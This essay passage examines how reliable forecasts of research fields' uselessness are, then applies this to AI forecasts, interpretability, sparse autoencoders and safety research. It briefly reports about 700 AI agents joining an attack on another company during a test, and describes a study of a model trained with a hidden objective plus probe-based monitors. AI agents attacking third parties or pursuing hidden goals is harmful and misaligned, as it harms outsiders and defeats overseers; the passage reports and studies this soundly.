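A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made the first of these mistakes in 1940, when it concluded that gas turbines were impractical for aircraft. It estimated that a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while existing engines weighed just over one. Within a year the British had a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee's estimate was nearly 40 times too high, even though the question was one of ordinary engineering and involved no new science.

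Misjudged demand plays a much larger part in Rosenberg's examples than in the six cases, probably because he starts with inventions that worked. He acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal and that he chose important innovations. He also says that most attempts at innovation fail, so his examples show how people underrate successes but not how often sceptics are wrong.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who commented on Rosenberg's paper, pointed out that some negative predictions are still possible. If a mutation produced a 300-pound insect, a biologist could safely say that it would not survive. Mokyr saw little value in such predictions, because ruling out a few outcomes does not show which of the others will happen. But a forecast that a field will have no useful consequences is itself a negative prediction, and it is most reliable when it rests on a known physical limit, as the one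 about the insect does.

### Research with a mission

One objection to Polanyi and Rosenberg is that people often set out to make something useful and succeed. The United States tested an atomic bomb less than three years after Fermi's first reactor ran, and landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy proposed it. Nelson's (1959) literature survey, *The Economics of Invention*, found that the prospect of profit strongly motivates invention, and that demand and cost explain much of why some technologies advance faster than others. Companies would be wasting their money on research departments if uses were entirely unpredictable.

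Part of the reply is that these missions started late. Scientists had already discovered the neutron and fission by 1942, whereas a government that ordered an atomic bomb in 1900 would have got nothing. Polanyi explicitly excluded industrial and government laboratories, and he accepted that scientists may willingly turn to urgent public tasks in an emergency. Nelson also stressed that technical advances are hard to predict or plan, and he thought this helped explain why large industrial laboratories had not driven out independent inventors.

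Missions also fail. Rosenberg lists American programmes for synthetic fuels and an artificial heart among those that wasted money by committing early to one large project. He also criticises the government for concentrating so heavily on nuclear power that it neglected other energy sources and ways to save energy. He recommends that governments support a range of alternatives and decide in stages.

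The reply also has a weakness. If we judge whether a mission had the necessary knowledge by whether it succeeded, the reply fits any outcome and so can't help us predict one. The line between free and directed research is also less sharp than Polanyi made it. Karikó wanted to make medicines from the start, and while pursuing that goal she and Weissman discovered something basic about how cells recognise foreign RNA.

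Successful missions show that experts can sometimes predict a use they are aiming at, especially when the science is already known. But a forecast of no use also requires ruling out every other use, so these successes give it little support. The opposite argument, that any field deserves money because it may bring unexpected benefits, is no more helpful. As BBVA OpenMind points out, a government cannot work out from the likelihood of such benefits how large its science budget should be or how to divide it among fields.

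### Papers that other scientists overlooked

Scientists also take a long time to notice what their colleagues' work is good for. In 2004 Anthony van Raan, a Dutch researcher who studies citations, gave the name "sleeping beauties" to papers that go nearly uncited for years and then become heavily cited. Early searches found very few, but the results depended on arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper had to go nearly uncited.

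In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues at Indiana University measured the delay in a paper's recognition without using a cut-off. They drew a straight line from the paper's citations in its year of publication to those in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they subtracted the actual citations from the line's value, divided the difference by the actual citations (or by 1 if there were none), and added up the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily by two a year scores zero. One that receives no citations until the twentieth year after publication, and 40 in that year, scores 380.

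An analysis of 22 million papers found no clear boundary between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties", which attract little attention for years before being widely cited. The delays varied continuously. Many papers with long delays became important outside the discipline in which they were published. In 1958, for example, two chemists published a better way to make graphite oxide. Citations soared about fifty years later, after physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and chemists wanted graphite oxide as a raw material for it.

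This is good evidence that a few decades of neglect do not prove a paper worthless, but it has two limits. First, citations can lag behind use. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis drew most of its citations about a century later, although researchers had already been using the method for decades. Second, sleeping beauties are by definition papers that were eventually recognized. Most uncited papers stay uncited, so long neglect is still a reason to expect little from a paper, though not to be certain that it has no value.

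### The chance that the argument is wrong

Certainty is the subject of the last general argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss experts who give a tiny probability for some catastrophe. Such a figure is really the probability of the catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. To get the overall probability, one also has to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed:

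*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*),

where *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound.

The same formula works for a field's chance of finding a use. Suppose an expert's argument gives the field a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the field would then have a 20% chance. The overall chance is

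0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0209,

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the expert's figure. Nearly 96% of it comes from the possibility that the expert is wrong. Even if the expert had proved that a use was impossible, assuming the argument was sound, the chance would still be 2%. On these numbers, nobody should be more than 98% sure that the field will have no use.

The correction matters only for extreme claims. If the expert had said 30% instead of 0.1%, the correction would change it only to 29%. Ord and colleagues add that the stakes must also be high, since an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth considering.

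"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the result, and studies of hospital drug charts suggest that about 1–2% of doses are wrong. Rutherford's case against proton beams was sound in all three respects, but his model was too narrow to rule out atomic power in general because it left out neutrons.

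Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. One safety study for a particle collider used about 30 steps to put the chance of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it was meant to estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at a later collider.

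Ord and colleagues argue that when a stated probability is extremely low, almost any correction will raise it, even though flawed arguments can also overstate probabilities. A more serious difficulty is estimating the other numbers. They acknowledge that the hardest is usually the probability of the event if the argument fails. In the example above, changing it from 20% to 2% lowers the answer from 2.1% to 0.3%. The base rate for similar fields is probably the best starting point, because a forecaster whose argument about a particular field fails knows little more about that field than the base rate.

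A forecaster can justify more confidence by finding a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and either one, if sound, would put the chance of a use at 0.1%, both fail only 1% of the time. The overall chance of a use then drops from 2.1% to 0.3%. The cold fusion panel came close to having two such arguments, because the missing neutrons and the lack of excess heat in most closed cells were separate kinds of evidence. The failures at Stanford and SRI to train networks with several layers were not independent evidence, though they looked like it, because both groups used units that could only be on or off.

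## What the record means for forecasts about AI research

People who doubt today's AI research make at least four different claims, which their audiences often confuse. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that making such models bigger brings smaller and smaller gains. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add little to economic output. Others expect research on AI safety, or one branch of it, to achieve little. Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false, and only the last comes close to forecasting that a research field will have no useful consequences.

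### LeCun on language models

In a lecture in April 2026, LeCun said investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry that was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence. He called this "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He argued that a system that acts in the world needs a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. Without one, the system can't compare plans before choosing one. In September he told an audience in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

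LeCun is not predicting that this research will be useless. At Davos in January, he acknowledged that existing systems can pass the bar exam and write code, according to Fortune (2026), and at Brown he saw huge potential for AI in materials science. He doubts one method and favours another, which his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop, so he has a stake in the answer. Still, he separates the method from the goal more carefully than Minsky and Papert did.

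LeCun gave no date for his claim about language models, but he did give one for progress toward human intelligence. He said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path to it, without having reached it. Someone could score that forecast in April 2031, given a definition of human intelligence. The claim about language models is harder to score because developers now also train these models on images, reward them for solving problems and connect them to other software. If such a system matched people at everything, LeCun could reply that it was no longer a language model.

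LeCun also pointed out that for 70 years AI had always been harder than researchers expected. That is a good reason to expect delays, but it applies to world models too.

### Marcus on scaling

The title of Marcus's best-known forecast, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), is firmer than its text. In the essay, published in the magazine Nautilus, he wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3, then the best-known language model, were more fluent but had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, and wrote that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years.

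Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most things people can. That description is narrower than the essay, which also suggested that the gains from scaling were already tailing off.

Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, count against the suggestion that gains were tailing off. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, which still leaves an increase of about seventyfold. In May METR put another model at 16 hours or more, the most that its tasks can reliably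 measure.

The narrower claim about AGI remains open. Much of the improvement came from training models to reason at length and letting them run code, not only from making them bigger. Marcus has argued that running code is the kind of symbol manipulation he asked for. In September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

### Acemoglu's estimate

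Acemoglu's forecast has the clearest method and a deadline. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he circulated in 2024, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He used a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

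Acemoglu started from estimates that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that using it would be cost-effective for about 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives the 4.6% of tasks that he cited in Fortune (2024). With an average saving of just over 14% on those tasks, the gain is 0.66%. He then lowered the estimate because the available experiments covered mostly easy tasks. In June 2026 he still expected about 0.55%, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

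Acemoglu also told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. So his forecast depends partly on claims like LeCun's. If AGI arrives before 2034, his estimate will probably be wrong.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applied the same framework to newer experiments and got about 20%, thirty times as much. In those experiments, people using AI were 81.3% more productive than people without it. The calculation assumes that better models will cut task time by another 8% a year, so that by the middle of the decade a task will take about 66% (0.92⁵) as long as it does with current models.

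Better tools explain only a small part of the difference. Someone 1.813 times as productive needs 55% of the original time, and 66% of that is 36%, a saving of 64%. On Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, a 64% saving adds only about 2.9% to productivity, even if labour is the only cost. If labour on all those tasks were free, the gain would be 4.6%. To reach 20%, AI must affect a much larger share of the economy than Acemoglu allowed, so the main disagreement is about where firms will find AI worth using, which ALPAC also misjudged for translation.

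Early economic data do not settle the question. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote that gains from AI were now visible, because the US government had cut its figure for jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 although the economy had continued to grow. A year of growth with little hiring can have other causes, though. Another economist, Torsten Slok, saw no sign of AI in the statistics on employment, productivity or inflation, according to Fortune (2026). Alex Imas, who keeps a running review called *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March 2026 and now sees signs of gains in the aggregate data. A gain of 20% over a decade is about 1.8% a year, which would be hard for economists to miss for long, but a gain of 0.66% is less than 0.07% a year, far too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

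### Safety research and the Mars comparison

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that the problem might arise in the far future but claimed that nobody needed the research yet. This resembles ALPAC's "no emergency" more than Rutherford's "moonshine".

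The comparison was a reasonable description of the systems of 2015, but it ignored how long research takes, which matters when deciding when to start. Studies of patents and medicines suggest that basic work often takes two decades to find a use, so a problem expected in 2035 would have justified starting in 2015. Trouble came well before 2035. METR reported in August 2026 that, during a test the month before, about 700 of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face.

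The broader claim that safety research will produce nothing useful is already false. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system using people's judgments of which of two behaviours is better. Developers later used this method to make chatbots follow instructions. Critics can fairly reply that the method did more to make AI popular than to make it safe. If so, it was a spin-off, and whether safety research will reach its main goal is still an open question.

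### The case against interpretability

The sharpest recent dismissal is of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which parts of a trained network produce which behaviour. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say more than a decade of this work has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. They want funders to scale it down and, when setting strategy, to "assume it will not work out". They give no date for their forecast, and they would let some research continue.

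They support their case partly with a list of disappointing results. One technique highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network, but it produced much the same highlights after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in a language model seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different collection of text. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind a single task in a large model, but their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

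Their other argument is that large models are too complex to explain briefly. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. An explanation that short must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong argument against ever having a complete explanation that a person can grasp, but a much weaker one against partial explanations, since a way to detect one kind of deception is useful even to an engineer who doesn't understand the rest of the model.

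Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons at once, an approach that Hendrycks helped develop. By contrast, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also expects interpretability to help biologists understand what models have learned about DNA and proteins. If that work led to a medicine, a forecast that interpretability would have no use would be wrong, even if the work made no AI system safer.

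### Why DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team supplied better evidence by testing its own preferred tool, the sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, few of which correspond to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Researchers hope each entry stands for one recognisable concept.

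Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if these dictionaries would be useful for ambitious tasks, they should already be useful for something. They tried using them to detect when users were asking a chatbot for harmful help. Their training set had 4,046 prompts, and a harder test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with disguises absent from the training set. They compared the dictionaries with a linear probe, which adds up the model's original numbers using weights fitted to labelled examples.

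The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the harder test. A single dictionary entry could not fit the training data. About 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on the harder test, and extra training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team explained why it stopped most of its basic research on sparse autoencoders, so we don't have to infer its forecast from the decision. It thought these tools were unlikely to transform the field "any time soon", and added that they "plausibly never will". It wrote that they were not useless and that it might return to them if somebody solved their main problems. This forecast is much more careful than "assume it will not work out", and it covers only one kind of tool.

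Other tests had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting flaws in data, where the tool had looked promising. The paper did not rule out other uses. Two of the DeepMind researchers also worked on that study, so the results are not fully independent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

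Some evidence suggests that examining a model's internals is useful. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the one that could only talk to it failed. The successful teams had several tools, so the exercise does not show how much sparse autoencoders contributed. DeepMind's negative result also came with a positive one. Linear probes also read a model's internal activity, and Smith and colleagues expect that developers can already use them as monitors that need little computation.

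Most of the doubt about sparse autoencoders is justified. Extending it to every attempt to explain a network's internal workings repeats what Minsky and Papert did when they extended their doubts about single-layer perceptrons to deeper ones, though Hendrycks and Hiscott can cite more failures than Minsky and Papert could.

### Forecasts that expected too little

A few forecasts about AI have proper scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks for specialists and for superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Some questions asked how AI systems would do on standard tests. In 2025 the institute looked up what probability each group had given to the results that actually occurred:

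| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters had the better general record but did worse on the Olympiad question, with a logarithmic penalty of 3.8 compared with the specialists' 2.5. However, all four results depended on how fast AI improved, so the errors are much weaker evidence than four independent errors would be.

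The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In a 2026 report, it judged from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. That spring, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, under a demanding definition of AGI. The earlier errors are a reason to expect AGI sooner than those dates, but they don't show how much sooner. They also don't refute Acemoglu, because a model can improve quickly on tests while firms find few profitable uses for it.

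### Forecasts that promised too much

In 2016 the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years neural networks would do better than radiologists, though he allowed that it might take ten. Marcus pointed out in 2022 that no radiologist had lost a job to a machine. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress.

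Hinton was partly right about the technology, since programs now match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as finding particular abnormalities in scans. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and take responsibility for a diagnosis. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about timing. If medical schools had taken his advice, they would have created a shortage that took years to repair.

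*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gave dates for rapid progress towards AI that surpasses people. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded its predictions for 2025, they found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something predicted for two years after publication would take about three. Although the forecast was too fast, it was far more informative than one with no dates. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were grading their own work, but the result they reported was unflattering.

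### Predicting which ideas will work

Researchers have also tested whether people can predict the results of individual AI projects. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards. The task was to predict which idea had done better on a set of tests. They trained a language model on 6,000 pairs, gave it a program that looked up earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs from papers published after the original model's training data ended.

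Their system chose correctly 77% of the time, while ordinary language models did no better than chance. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, 25 experts got 48.9% right and the system got 64.4%. These figures match 22 and 29 correct answers out of 45, so the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be from about 35% to 63%, and the system's lead could be partly luck. On unpublished ideas, which nobody could have read about, the system got 63.6%.

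*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) gave models a similar task, using 18,438 pairs of solutions to data problems. Given a checked report on the data, the models picked the better solution 61.5% of the time without running either. In SciPredict, a 2026 test with 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, experts got only about 20% right and models got between 14% and 26%. But the experts were better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they thought hardest to predict to about 80% on those they thought easiest, while the models' accuracy hardly changed with their confidence.

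These results support taking an expert's confidence seriously when the forecast is about a specific experiment that will soon have a result. They give little reason to trust confident forecasts about a whole field over decades, which nobody has tested in this way. The comparisons between pairs also leave out most failures, because researchers rarely publish ideas that did not work at all.

### Making such a forecast useful

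A forecaster who doubts a field of AI research should name the method, the use and the date. The four claims lack different things, and small changes would make each one easier to score:

| Forecaster | What is missing | A version that somebody could score |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Which systems count as language models | By April 2031, no robot controlled mainly by a model trained on text will do ordinary housework in unfamiliar homes |
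| Marcus | A measure and a date | The length of task that METR's best-scoring model can complete will not double in the next year |
| Acemoglu | A probability | AI will add less than 2% to US productivity by 2034, with 80% confidence |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | A use and a date | By May 2030, no leading developer will have delayed a model because of a danger that only mechanistic interpretability revealed |

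These wordings and the 80% are illustrations, and the forecasters might not accept them. Each of the other three would need a probability too.

The probability matters most when someone uses the forecast to decide on precautions. If a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $2 billion, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 2.5%. An adviser who says 1% when the evidence supports 5% reverses the decision, and accounting for the chance that the adviser's argument is flawed can easily change the estimate by that much.

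Planning for being wrong also means deciding in advance what would change the plan. Smith and colleagues did this when they said that progress on the tool's main problems would be a reason to return to it. A laboratory that closes a line of research could keep one or two people on it to repeat the decisive test each year. This costs little, and the laboratory would not have to rebuild its expertise from nothing if the result began to change.

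### What doubt about pessimists leaves open

Evidence that pessimists have been overconfident does not support any particular optimistic forecast. Suppose somebody is 90% sure that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2035 and, after seeing the scores from the 2022 tournament, lowers this to 75%. This raises their probability that it will arrive by then from 10% to 25%. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2035, that is less than 3% a year, which is too low to justify predicting that AGI will arrive in 2028.

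Optimists also need evidence about the method they favour. LeCun could be wrong about language models but still right that human-level intelligence is more than five years away. If Acemoglu's 0.66% is too low, the true figure could still be 3%, which is much closer to his estimate than to 20%.
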